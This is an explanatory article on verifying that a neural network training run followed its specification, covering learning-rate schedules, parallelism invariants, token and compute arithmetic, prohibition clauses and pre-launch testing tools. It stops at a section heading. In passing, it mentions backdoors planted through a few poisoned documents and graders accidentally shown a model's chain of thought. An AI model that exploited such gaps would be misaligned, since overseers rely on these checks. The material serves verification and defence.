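# Using training logs to check that a neural network was trained as specified

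## What a training run does, what it records and what it is supposed to do

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it does a task well. For a large language model, this takes many processors and a long time. Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts openly available models, used 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for nearly a month to train SmolLM3, according to its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The model has 3 billion weights and learned from 11 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before training.

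The specification of a training run is the plan that people state in advance. It covers the data, the model, the settings, the objective, the budget and anything the run must not do. The training log is everything that software records during the run. Checking the log against the specification can help establish whether the run went as planned. Engineers want to know this because a bug can waste weeks of computing. Others have legal reasons. Hugging Face notes that some organizations in regulated industries train their own models because they must know exactly what went into a model and be able to prove it to regulators.

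### One training step

A training run repeats a cycle called the training step thousands or millions of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into a forward pass, a backward pass, gradient accumulation and a weight update.

In the forward pass, the model takes in sequences of tokens and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions were. Language models usually use cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

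One GPU rarely has enough memory to process at once all the text used for a single weight update, which is called the batch. The program therefore splits the batch into mini-batches, processes them one at a time and adds up their gradients. Avesani and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, on one GPU that could hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, or 32,768 tokens. With a batch of 524,288 tokens, the program has to process 16 mini-batches before each update.

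Many training recipes clip the gradient before the update. The program computes the gradient's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if the norm exceeds a limit, scales the gradient down so that its norm equals the limit. With a limit of 1.0, a gradient of norm 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction. If the log records only the norm before clipping, a reviewer cannot use it to confirm that clipping took place.

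The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so a weight with small but steady gradients still moves. It also pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

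The learning rate changes over the run according to a schedule. In the settings that Hugging Face published for its small test models, the rate climbs in a straight line to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup) and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.00005 at step 20,000. If q is the fraction of the falling phase that has passed, the rate is:

lowest rate + ½ × (peak rate − lowest rate) × (1 + cos πq)

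At step 11,000, halfway down, the rate should therefore be 0.000275, and anyone with the log can look up whether it was.

This warmup is unusually long by one rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1–5% of all steps as typical when a model trains from scratch, and 2,000 steps out of 20,000 is 10%. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) also used 2,000 warmup steps out of 20,000. Neither choice is an error, because a run conforms if it matches its own specification. Common practice matters only where the specification refers to it.

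### Copied weights and split weights

Large runs split the work among many numbered worker processes, called ranks, each of which usually controls one GPU. In data parallelism, every rank holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The ranks then combine their gradients, so each applies the same update and the copies stay identical.

Tensor parallelism divides individual layers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the program cuts a large matrix of weights into chunks, multiplies the input by each chunk separately and joins the results. Each rank is therefore supposed to hold different numbers. Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of consecutive layers to different GPUs, which pass their results to one another. ZeRO and FSDP are variants of data parallelism that save memory by dividing up what plain data parallelism would copy. *BASP*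 (2026), a paper on training with long sequences, lists three levels of ZeRO: one that divides the optimizer's averages, one that divides the gradients and one that divides the weights.

A single GPU can hold both copied and split weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of tensor parallelism that splits the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, but keeps a full copy of the LayerNorm layers on each GPU. LayerNorm layers rescale the values passing through the model and hold less than 1% of its weights, so splitting them would save little memory. On two ranks of such a run, the LayerNorm weights must be equal at every step, while the attention weights will normally differ.

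Jiang and colleagues call a rule like this, which should hold throughout training, a training invariant. Its precondition is the circumstances in which it applies. Here, the weight must be a copied one, and the values must come from the same layer and the same step. Without this precondition, the rule would raise an alarm at every split layer. The fault that went unnoticed for ten days in the training of the language model BLOOM-176B violated exactly this rule.

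### Episodes, graders and rewards

Next-token prediction has a known right answer at every position. Reinforcement learning, which developers often apply afterwards, uses a score instead. An episode is one attempt at a task, from prompt to reward. The model receives the prompt and writes a response, a grader scores the episode, and the program turns the score into a reward. The update then makes responses more likely if their rewards were above average and less likely if they were below. Gradients, clipping and the optimizer work much as before.

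The response often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's safety documentation for o3 and o4-mini describes reinforcement learning that leads a model to produce a long chain of thought. The grader may be a simple program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code, or another language model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders that read a transcript of the episode and produce a score, which informs the reward.

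Reinforcement learning makes checking harder in two ways. The model generates much of its own training text, so a list of data files no longer describes what it learned from. The specification may also restrict what the grader reads. Some developers want graders to see the answer but not the chain of thought, and Redwood Research recounts that OpenAI accidentally broke this restriction in some runs.

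### The layers of a training log

Training logs differ between teams, but most of their contents fall into six layers, which the table lists roughly from coarse to fine.

| Layer | What it holds | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Data sources and their proportions, model size, batch size, learning-rate schedule, clipping limit, parallelism | What the program received as instructions |
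| Summary curves | One number per step or evaluation, such as loss, gradient norm or a test score | Whether the run as a whole behaves as expected |
| System metrics | Tokens per second, GPU temperature, memory use | Whether the machines work normally |
| Traces | Function calls and the states of tensors (arrays of numbers such as weights and gradients), with step and rank | Which operations ran, in what order and on what values |
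| Checkpoints | The model's weights at one step, usually with the optimizer's state | What the model had become by then |
| Stored episodes | Prompt, chain of thought, answer, the exact text given to the grader, score and reward | What the run rewarded |

The settings file comes closest to a specification, and many teams treat it as one, but it may disagree with what people say about the run. Hugging Face's playbook states that its 1-billion-weight test model trained on 45 billion tokens. The settings that follow give 8 GPUs, 16 mini-batches per GPU, 3 sequences per mini-batch and 4,096 tokens per sequence. That is about 1.57 million tokens per step, or about 31 billion tokens over the run's 20,000 steps. The gap may be just an editing mistake, but a checker would have to ask which figure the team intended.

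More detailed layers of the record take more storage. Jiang and colleagues traced a very small run, with 2 GPUs and a model of 70 million weights, and obtained about 92,000 records, or 50 megabytes, per step. At that rate, 20,000 steps would fill a terabyte, whereas the loss curve for the same run would be a list of 20,000 numbers. When their tool, TrainCheck, monitors a real run, it therefore records only the calls and values needed to check its rules.

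Checkpoints take less storage than a full trace because the program saves them only occasionally. Each one includes the optimizer's state because AdamW needs its running averages to continue correctly. The training transcript consists of the data, code, settings and random seeds needed to repeat a stretch of training. If someone keeps the transcript as well as the checkpoints, a second party can start from one checkpoint, repeat the stretch and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

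### Conformity and success

A specification is too broad to check all at once, so it is checked one clause at a time. A clause is a statement that can be checked separately, such as "the learning rate peaks at 0.0005 after 2,000 steps" or "no customer emails enter the training data." A departure is any point where the executed run differs from the specification, whether or not the difference makes the model worse.

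A silent error is a fault that makes the training wrong without raising an exception or stopping the run. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates bugs that crash or hang a program from silent bugs, which cause wrong outputs, wrong gradients or slow performance without any error message. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on checking distributed training, uses a similar definition and adds that the developer did not expect the outcome.

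Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. User code and training frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8% and other factors for 4%. In one case the program never reset the accumulated gradients between steps, so old gradients carried over into new updates. The hardware cases overlap with silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. The percentages cover only errors that someone noticed, diagnosed and wrote up, so they are a weak guide to how common each cause is in practice.

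Silent errors and departures overlap without being the same thing. Jiang and colleagues' collection includes poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function. If the specification asked for that loss function, the run did not depart from it, however bad the model turned out. A departure can also leave the model unharmed or even improve it. Conformity (did the run follow its specification?) and success (is the model good?) therefore need separate tests. Suppose that a bank trains a model to answer customers' questions, and that its specification sets a learning rate, requires the program to shuffle the documents and forbids the use of customer emails. All four combinations are possible:

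| | The model is good | The model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The run followed its specification** | The program uses the approved data and settings, and the model answers well. | The specification contains a learning rate ten times too high. The program applies it exactly, and the model answers poorly. |
| **The run broke its specification** | A script adds the forbidden emails. They resemble real questions, and the model answers better than planned. | The program skips the shuffling, sees the documents grouped by topic, and produces a model that answers poorly. |

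Benchmark scores can distinguish the columns but not the rows. In the case of the emails, a good score would, if anything, discourage people from looking further.

The training of SmolLM3 shows how hard it can be to tell the rows apart in practice. For two days the loss fell and test scores rose, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the checkpoints scored worse than those of an older model of 1.7 billion weights at the same stage. The engineers suspected tensor parallelism, which the older model had not needed, so they trained a smaller model with and without it. The run without it served as a reference run, which is a trusted run to compare with the one under test. The comparison confirmed their suspicion. The program had given every tensor-parallel rank the same random seed, so the separate pieces of each split layer started from correlated values. Hugging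 Face fixed the bug and restarted the run from the beginning.

The engineers took for granted that the pieces of a split layer start out independent of one another, and this bug broke that assumption. It may not have broken any written requirement, because the settings contained one seed and the program used it.

Anyone who checks a run therefore has to decide what to check, which signals can be used to check it, and when a clean log is misleading. For SmolLM3, the relevant clause of the specification would have concerned the starting weights on each rank. The loss curve alone could not show whether the run met that clause, but a comparison of checkpoints could raise suspicion and a reference run could confirm it. Other runs can also have misleading curves. *TTrace* reports that training programs with silent bugs may produce loss and gradient-norm curves similar to those of a correct program.

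## Writing the specification so that a log can confirm or refute it

The engineers who trained SmolLM3 expected the pieces of each split layer to start from independent values. A log can confirm this expectation only if someone first rewrites it as a checkable clause. Such a clause has five parts: an observable (a quantity that software can record), a test that the observable must pass, the precondition under which the test applies, the tolerance (how far a value may stray before the test fails) and how often to record the observable. "At step 4,750,000 the optimizer applies a learning rate of 0.0001, to within rounding" has most of these parts, while "Use a suitable learning rate" has none.

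Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on 10 trillion tokens. It has 400 GPUs in 100 groups of four, and each group holds one copy of the model, with the attention layers split four ways. Each group processes 5 sequences of 4,000 tokens per step, so the batch is 100 × 5 × 4,000 = 2 million tokens and the run takes 5 million steps. The learning-rate schedule follows the one in *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of that model. The rate climbs to 0.0002 over 2,000 steps, stays there, and falls in a straight line to zero over the last 10% of the run. The company then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that must not have access to the chain of thought.

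### Five kinds of clause

The company's clauses fall into five kinds: set values, relations, totals, prohibitions and expected outcomes.

| Kind | Clause | Observable | Test and tolerance | Precondition | When to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set value | The learning rate follows the schedule | Rate the optimizer applies | Matches the formula to one part in a million | Steps count from 1 | Every step |
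| Relation | Copied LayerNorm weights are equal on all GPUs | Hash of the weights on each rank | Exact equality | Same layer, same step, after the update | Every 1,000 steps |
| Total | The model learns from 10 trillion tokens | Tokens in the loss, summed over the 100 groups | Exactly 2 million per step | Pretraining only, without steps repeated after a crash | Every step, with a running sum |
| Total | 3% of the tokens are mathematics | Tokens in the loss, by source | 3%, give or take 0.01 points, over the run | A fixed list assigns each file to a source | Every 1,000 steps |
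| Prohibition | No test questions enter training | Identity of every training document | No matches | The record is complete and "match" has a definition | Every document |
| Prohibition | The grader never receives the chain of thought | Exact text sent to the grader | No cases | The record covers all graders and repeated calls | Every episode |
| Expected outcome | The loss resembles that of the reference run | Loss on fixed text | Within 0.02 | Same tokenizer, text and number of tokens seen | Every evaluation |

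Set values are the easiest to check, because the right answer is known in advance and the tolerance only has to cover rounding. Recording the learning rate at every step takes about 20 megabytes for the whole run. The specification still has to state exactly when each value applies, including how steps are counted. During the warmup the rate rises by 0.0000001 per step, so if the training program counts from 0 and the checker counts from 1, their values differ by 0.1% at step 1,000, and the checker raises a false alarm. The specification also has to list exceptions. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with a weight decay of 0.1, the setting for AdamW's pull toward zero, but removed it from the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, so a clause that required 0.1 everywhere would fail on a correct run.

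A relation compares two recorded values, so you can check it without knowing what either should be. For example, copied weights should match bit for bit, so the tolerance is zero. The software can store a hash instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes.

A tolerance of zero is too strict when two computers add the same numbers in different orders, because they round after each addition. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on an openly published training run, explains that different hardware groups long sums differently, so the same recipe normally yields slightly different weights. A clause that compares runs on different machines therefore needs either a nonzero tolerance or software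 that fixes the order of additions in every sum.

The missing SmolLM3 clause would also have stated a relation, that the pieces of a split layer have a correlation near zero before the first update. Two independent pieces with a million weights each typically have a correlation of about 0.001 by chance, so a limit of 0.005 would rarely raise a false alarm. The program would need to record the correlation only once.

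A specification that gives a total should state the period it covers. In OPEN-1B, a seeded random choice decides which source supplies the next document. If the invented run does the same and its documents average 1,000 tokens, each batch holds about 2,000 documents, of which 60 should be mathematics. Chance alone will often move that number between 45 and 75, or from 2.2% to 3.8% of the batch. Over 10 billion documents, the variation in the percentage nearly disappears. A tolerance of 0.01 percentage points is therefore reasonable for the whole run but too tight for a single batch. Some specifications set requirements for every batch. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose training reserved a fixed share of each batch for data that an automatic selector would have discarded, including text in Indian languages. A correct total at the end could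 not confirm that each batch met this requirement, since a surplus in some batches can make up for a shortage in others.

Shares also depend on how people sort the data. For SmolLM3's first stage of 8 trillion tokens, the announcement gives 12% code and Hugging Face's playbook gives 10%. This difference of 160 billion tokens may come only from labeling, because the announcement lists StackExchange, a collection of questions and answers, under code, while the playbook lists it with English web text. The table therefore requires a fixed list that assigns each file to a source.

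Expected outcomes are the weakest evidence of conformity, but they can reveal mistakes that no clause covers. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that compares how fast computers train the same models, relies on them. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, provides software that writes logs and checks them for compliance. Dell Technologies describes one checker that tests submissions against the rules and another that compares each model's learning speed with that of reference runs. A submission can fail the second check, which is meant to catch models that learn faster than the reference runs. In one version 5.1 benchmark, according to AMD, participants may tune only the batch size, learning rate and warmup length, and every evaluation uses the same 1,024 sequences in the same order. Without fixed evaluation text, a difference in loss could come from the text instead of the model.

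### Requested and executed values

A settings file records only what someone requested. Before a setting affects any weight, the program may fill in defaults, accept a command-line override, restore an old value from a checkpoint or apply the setting to only some layers. Many programs save a resolved configuration, which is the settings file after defaults and overrides. This is better evidence, but it is still a list of instructions, and a bug later in the program can prevent any of them from taking effect.

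*Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) reports the resolved configuration separately from an "executed" record of the stage in which an existing model was trained further on telecommunications text. The executed record lists 212,559 training records, 47,975,711 consumed tokens and 3,322 optimizer steps, and identifies the datasets by hash. These figures allow checks that a configuration alone does not. Dividing records by steps gives 63.99, which fits a single pass through the data in batches of 64, with 3,321 full batches and a last one of 15. If the configuration had specified batches of 128, it would not have matched the executed record.

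The reliability of a logged value depends on where the program reads it. The program should read the learning rate from the optimizer at the moment of the update, because the scheduler may compute a rate that never reaches the optimizer. Likewise, the data loader, which fetches training text, can count the tokens it was asked for, but some of those tokens may never affect the model. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on conversations, the program masked the loss on the user's turns and on the results of tool calls, so the model read those tokens but did not learn to predict them. The number of tokens loaded differs slightly from the number predicted even in ordinary pretraining. OPEN-1B's loader cuts text into windows of 4,097 tokens, and each window yields 4,096 predictions because the first token has nothing before it.

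A clause about how much the model learned to predict needs a counter inside the loss calculation that adds up the positions contributing to the loss. Other clauses need counters elsewhere. For example, a bug in the code that prepared SmolLM3's conversations deleted every system message, the text that tells an assistant how to behave, and the team discovered it by chatting with intermediate checkpoints. A count of system-message tokens at the model's input would have been zero from the first step. A count in the loss calculation would also be zero in a correct run if the program masked those messages.

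In reinforcement learning the gap can be much larger. A program may generate 100 responses and train on the best 10. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats admitting, storing, reusing and retiring generated episodes as a separate management task. An episode may therefore be used in several updates or in none. A specification should state whether "one million episodes" means episodes generated, graded or used in an update, and the log should count all three.

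Published runs differ in how much of this they preserve. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a paper on small Romanian models, lists losses, gradient norms, learning rate, speed, memory use and descriptions of the configuration among its logged data. These are enough to check many set values and expected outcomes, but they don't identify the documents the model was trained on. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026), the paper on the Korean model Aether-7B, lists the complete training log, the data recipe with token counts, the training code and its launch scripts as released. OPEN-1B's developers published the full pretraining dataset, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

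It also matters whether anyone keeps the record. Shravan marks which of his claims rest on released files, which on saved logs, and which on records of training sessions that nobody put in durable storage. A company can make the same distinction before training starts by noting next to each clause where its evidence will be stored and for how long.

### Why prohibitions need a complete record

If the specification sets a value for the learning rate, a single different reading in the log can show that the run didn't follow it, and a few thousand matching readings can be fairly strong evidence that it did. A prohibition covers everything that happened during training, so one exception anywhere violates it.

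Suppose that 100 of the 10 billion documents in the invented run are forbidden. A reviewer who inspects a random sample of one million documents has about a 1% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to inspect roughly 300 million. If a sample of one million contains no forbidden documents, the reviewer can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the whole dataset contains fewer than about 30,000. That might be acceptable for spam, but not for data that can do harm in tiny amounts. Donaghy and colleagues argue that probabilistic checks of training data could miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, because a few data points are enough to create one.

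The practical solution is to replace the prohibition "no test questions enter training" with a positive requirement, "every training document is on the approved list." The company can search the listed documents for test questions before the run begins, and during the run the program only has to record each document's number and hash. At 40 bytes per document, these records take up 400 gigabytes, which is large for a log but small for a run of this size.

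The search still depends on what counts as a match. Hugging Face recommends looking for sequences of consecutive words that appear in both the training data and the test. This finds copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation, so the clause should name the method and cover only the matches that method can find.

The list could also be incomplete, which a token total can reveal. If the listed documents add up to 9.99 trillion tokens and the counter in the loss reads 10 trillion, then 10 billion tokens came from somewhere else. The comparison works only if separate parts of the program produce the two numbers. The hashes are still needed to detect a document that someone swapped for another of the same length, because the swap leaves the total unchanged.

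OPEN-1B's design makes the record much smaller. The order of the training data depends only on a random seed and the lists of files, and stays the same if the number of GPUs changes. Each saved state holds the number of documents consumed from each source, the state of the random-number generator and a few other values. Anyone with the dataset can then work out which documents each step should have used. Confirming that the program used them requires repeating steps and comparing the results.

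No one can approve a list of the grader's inputs in advance, because the model writes new text in every episode. The program therefore has to store the exact text of every call to the grader, since a setting such as "hide reasoning: yes" records only what was requested.

### Checking steps, tokens, computation and time against one another

The size of the invented run can be expressed in four ways, and arithmetic connects them:

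steps = 10 trillion tokens ÷ 2 million tokens per step = 5 million

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³

time = (1.8 × 10²³) ÷ (400 GPUs × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 1,125,000 seconds, or about 13 days

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Each step of the invented run should therefore take 0.225 seconds, and each GPU should process about 22,000 tokens per second. Both figures can be checked within minutes of launch.

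The inputs must be exact. Engineers often write "2 million" for a batch of 2,097,152 tokens, which is 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. With that batch, 5 million steps would use almost 10.5 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same arithmetic. Developers may estimate computation either from the model and its tokens, as above, or from the hardware. The hardware formula multiplies the number of GPUs, the time, the peak speed and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the GPUs achieve. The Commission accepts an error of 30% and expects developers to document their assumptions. That margin suits a legal threshold but is too wide for checking conformity, because 30% of the invented run is 3 trillion tokens.

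Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates, and report that they usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. They can differ for several harmless reasons. The simple formula leaves out part of the work in the attention layers, which made a difference of about 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate should include only the active ones. Shravan's model stores 118.67 billion parameters and uses 5.93 billion at a time, so counting all of them would inflate the estimate twentyfold. Many programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. The Commission does not require developers to count this work, but it still takes GPU time. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the invented run's operations to 2.4 × 10²³ and its duration to about 17 days.

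A comparison can also be circular. Software often calculates utilization from the number of tokens processed per second, using the same factor of 6. If a checker puts that utilization into the hardware formula, the number of GPUs, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two estimates agree whatever happened during training. Similarly, a token count that the program gets by multiplying steps by the planned batch size assumes that the run used that batch size. A check needs numbers from separate sources, such as a token count estimated from the loss and the time from the cluster's records.

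SmolLM3's published figures pass a rough version of this test. Training 3 billion parameters on 11.2 trillion tokens takes about 2.0 × 10²³ operations. The hardware formula gives about 2.4 × 10²³, using 384 H100 GPUs, 24 days, the Commission's peak figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the 30% utilization that the team aimed for. The playbook's expected speed of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second must be per GPU, because 384 GPUs at that speed process about 11 trillion tokens in 24 days.

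The next table shows how various mistakes would affect the invented run if the GPUs kept their planned speed.

| What goes wrong | Steps | Tokens in the loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 million | 10 trillion | 13.0 days |
| The program drops half of each batch | 5 million | 5 trillion | 6.5 days |
| The program builds a model half the planned size | 5 million | 10 trillion | 6.5 days |
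| A tenth of the loaded tokens are padding | 5 million | 9 trillion | 13.0 days |
| A quarter of the weights never update | 5 million | 10 trillion | 11.9 days |
| After a crash halfway, the loader returns to the first document | 5 million | 10 trillion | 13.0 days |
| The learning rate is ten times too high | 5 million | 10 trillion | 13.0 days |
| The sources have the wrong proportions | 5 million | 10 trillion | 13.0 days |
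| One batch consists of 10,000 test questions | 5 million | 10 trillion | 13.0 days |

If the program drops half of each batch, the mistake is visible even when the log overstates the number of tokens. Processing ten trillion tokens in 6.5 days would require 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each GPU. That is 81% of an H100's peak, above the usual range of 20% to 60% given by Erben and colleagues. Only a count of the tokens included in the loss would reveal the padding, because the GPUs process padding like any other text. For each weight that never updates, the GPUs skip the two operations per token that would have computed its gradient. This shortens the run by only 8%, which ordinary variation in speed could hide, but comparing two checkpoints would reveal that the weights hadn't changed.

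The last four mistakes leave all the figures unchanged because they affect which text the model sees, or what the optimizer does with it, but not the amount of work. Finding them requires the clauses on learning rate, sources and document identities. For example, before the final launch of SmolLM3, the team's replacement data loader read consecutive sequences from the same document, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The number of tokens per step was correct and the speed was back on target. The engineers noticed the problem only because the loss curve looked noisier than before.

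## Testing the training program against a trusted reference before launch

A team can find many faults before the full run starts by running the training program for a few steps and comparing the results with known values. The easiest tests use values that follow from simple mathematics, such as the loss of an untrained model. A more thorough test compares the program's intermediate results with those of a simpler program that the team trusts, which is especially useful for finding mistakes in the code that divides the work among GPUs.

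### Tests that need only one batch

An untrained model has no reason to prefer one token to another. If its vocabulary has V tokens, it should give each of them a probability of about 1/V, so the first loss should be close to:

−ln(1/V) = ln V

If an untrained model gave every token equal probability, its loss would be ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, or 11.76 for 128,256 tokens. The actual loss is usually slightly higher because random starting weights give some tokens higher scores than others. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected loss is about ln V + s²/2, or 11.89 when s is 0.5.

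A very different value can point to the mistake. If the program adds up the loss over 32,768 tokens instead of averaging it, the first value will be about 385,000. If a tenth of the positions are padding, and the program leaves them out of the sum but still divides by the total number of positions, the value will be about 10.6. The test only works for an untrained model, since a trained one should start with a much lower loss.

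For the next test, the team trains the model repeatedly on the same small batch. A large model can memorize a few thousand tokens, so the loss should fall nearly to zero. If it doesn't, there is probably a serious fault in the loss calculation, the gradients or the optimizer.

The team can also save a copy of the weights, run one training step and compare. Every trainable layer should have changed, and every frozen layer should be unchanged. The step needs a nonzero learning rate, because if the warmup starts from zero, the first step changes nothing even in a correct program. Checking the gradients also helps, because AdamW's weight decay can change a weight whose gradient is zero.

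Engineers shared these tests as practical advice before researchers turned them into software. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) automated several of them for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, in a tool called *TFCheck*. It raised warnings on all 15 faulty programs they tried: four with real bugs, seven with deliberately altered code and four that they wrote to imitate known problems. One of its rules checks that the average update is between 0.01% and 10% of the average weight. This rule also needs a precondition in a large language-model run, because AdamW's first update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. With a rate of 0.0000001 at the first warmup step and a typical weight of 0.02, the update is only 0.0005% of the weight, so the rule would flag a correct run.

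In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) extended this work with a tool called TheDeepChecker. It checks the initial loss and duplicates a batch to see whether the loss doubles, which would mean the program adds losses instead of averaging them. They inserted coding bugs into three small networks and reported a precision of 90% and a recall of 96.4%. The recall somewhat overstates how well the tool finds bugs, because it counts alarms and one bug can set off several. In 3 of the 26 faulty programs, no alarm pointed to the bug itself. For badly chosen settings, precision was 77% and recall was 83.3%.

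One of these bugs shows why a team shouldn't rely on the finished model's accuracy. The last step of an image classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the possible labels. The altered program made them add up to 1 across the images in the batch instead. With this bug, the smaller network still classified 99.45% of test images correctly, compared with 99.35% without it. TheDeepChecker flagged the initial loss and found that the result for one image depended on the others in the batch.

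On 20 real faulty programs, TheDeepChecker found 7 of the 10 bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 8 of the 10 from GitHub projects. Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to data saved during training, found 6 in each group. A difference of three bugs in a sample this small is weak evidence that TheDeepChecker is better.

### What one-batch tests detect and miss

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) tested this approach on a much larger collection of models. His tool runs 18 checks on models written in PyTorch, another machine-learning library, and takes about a second for a typical small model. He inserted 17 kinds of faults into working models and counted a fault as detected only if the tool passed the original model and failed the altered one.

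The next table gives detection rates for some of these faults on the 103 models he used while developing the tool. The middle column gives the rates for torchtest, an older library that checks that all trainable weights change and that the outputs are finite.

| Inserted fault | Fitting one batch | Weights change | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| Gradients contain invalid numbers | 98% | 78% | 96% |
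| The program never calls one layer | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| A layer declared frozen still learns | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| The model ignores its attention mask | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Examples in a batch affect one another | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| The last layer's starting weights are 30 times too large | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fitting one batch misses most of these faults because the model can memorize the batch despite them. The last row is zero because torchtest2 reports an unusual initial loss as a warning, not a failure. If warnings are counted as detections, it detected 76% of those cases. A warning is reasonable here because some widely used image models with ten classes start with a loss two to six times the expected value.

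Gwardys then froze the tool and tried it on 191 models from families he hadn't used during development. torchtest2 detected 78% of the inserted faults, compared with 40% for torchtest, 48% for a monitor that checks the first 100 steps for signs of trouble, and 22% for fitting one batch. Of the 191 unaltered models, torchtest2 failed 11, torchtest failed 45, and the monitor failed 24. When Gwardys repeated the test with other random seeds, the number of models torchtest2 failed rose to 14. Eight of these were correct findings, five were false alarms, and one failed because he had tested it at a reduced size. The correct findings included three language models that ignored their attention mask, so padding could change their predictions.

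Another real bug was in GCViT, an image model in a popular library. torchtest2 replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the other examples stay the same, but GCViT's changed. The program divides each image into windows and gives every window some information about its whole image. For images A and B, it arranged the windows in the order A, A, B, B but supplied the information in the order A, B, A, B, so some windows received information about the wrong image. The prediction for an image could then depend on the other images in its batch, which the loss curve could not show.

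Gwardys wrote the tool and also chose the faults used to measure these detection rates. Real bugs are often in other parts of the program. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow, nine were silent bugs, and only three of those were within the tool's scope. Gwardys's tool could in principle detect 3 of the 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues. Most of the others were in the training loop, the data loader, the compiler or the code for distributed training. To test the distributed code, a team needs something to compare it with.

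### Comparing a distributed program with a single-device program

A program that trains a model on one GPU doesn't have to split weights or exchange gradients, so it has fewer places for mistakes. *TTrace* uses such a program as the reference. The distributed program should produce the same results, apart from rounding, if both have the same weights and data.

Teams commonly compare the loss curves of the training program and the reference, looking for a gap of a few percent. In one case, a mistake in the tensor parallelism code took about 4,000 iterations to produce a 3% gap, and training the reference for that long took 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace, which compares the values inside the model instead, found the same mistake from a single iteration in 54 seconds.

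The tool gives both programs the same starting weights and input. It records the inputs and outputs of each part of the model in the forward pass, the gradients from the backward pass, and the weights after the update. Setting it up takes fewer than ten lines of code, plus a description of how the distributed program should split each tensor.

Before comparing two tensors, TTrace has to establish that they represent the same thing. It labels each one with its iteration, mini-batch, tensor type and the part of the model it belongs to. The names in a distributed program can be misleading because each GPU may number its own layers from zero. For example, if an eight-layer model has two pipeline stages and each stage holds two separate pairs of layers, the first stage has layers 0, 1, 4 and 5 of the full model. The program may call layer 4 "layer 0 of the second pair," so TTrace has to convert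 that name back to layer 4.

TTrace also puts the pieces of split tensors back in order and checks that no row is missing or duplicated. If four GPUs divide an embedding table with 128,256 rows, each should hold 32,064. For copied tensors, TTrace checks that the copies match. In plain data parallelism, for example, if gradients differ between ranks after they should have been combined, this suggests that the program skipped that step.

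TTrace then measures how far the reassembled tensor B is from the reference tensor A:

relative error = ||A − B|| / ||A||

The double bars mean the norm, calculated the same way as for gradients. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.05), the difference has a norm of 0.05 and A has a norm of 5, so the relative error is 0.01. Dividing by the norm of A puts errors in large and small tensors on the same scale.

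### How much rounding error to expect

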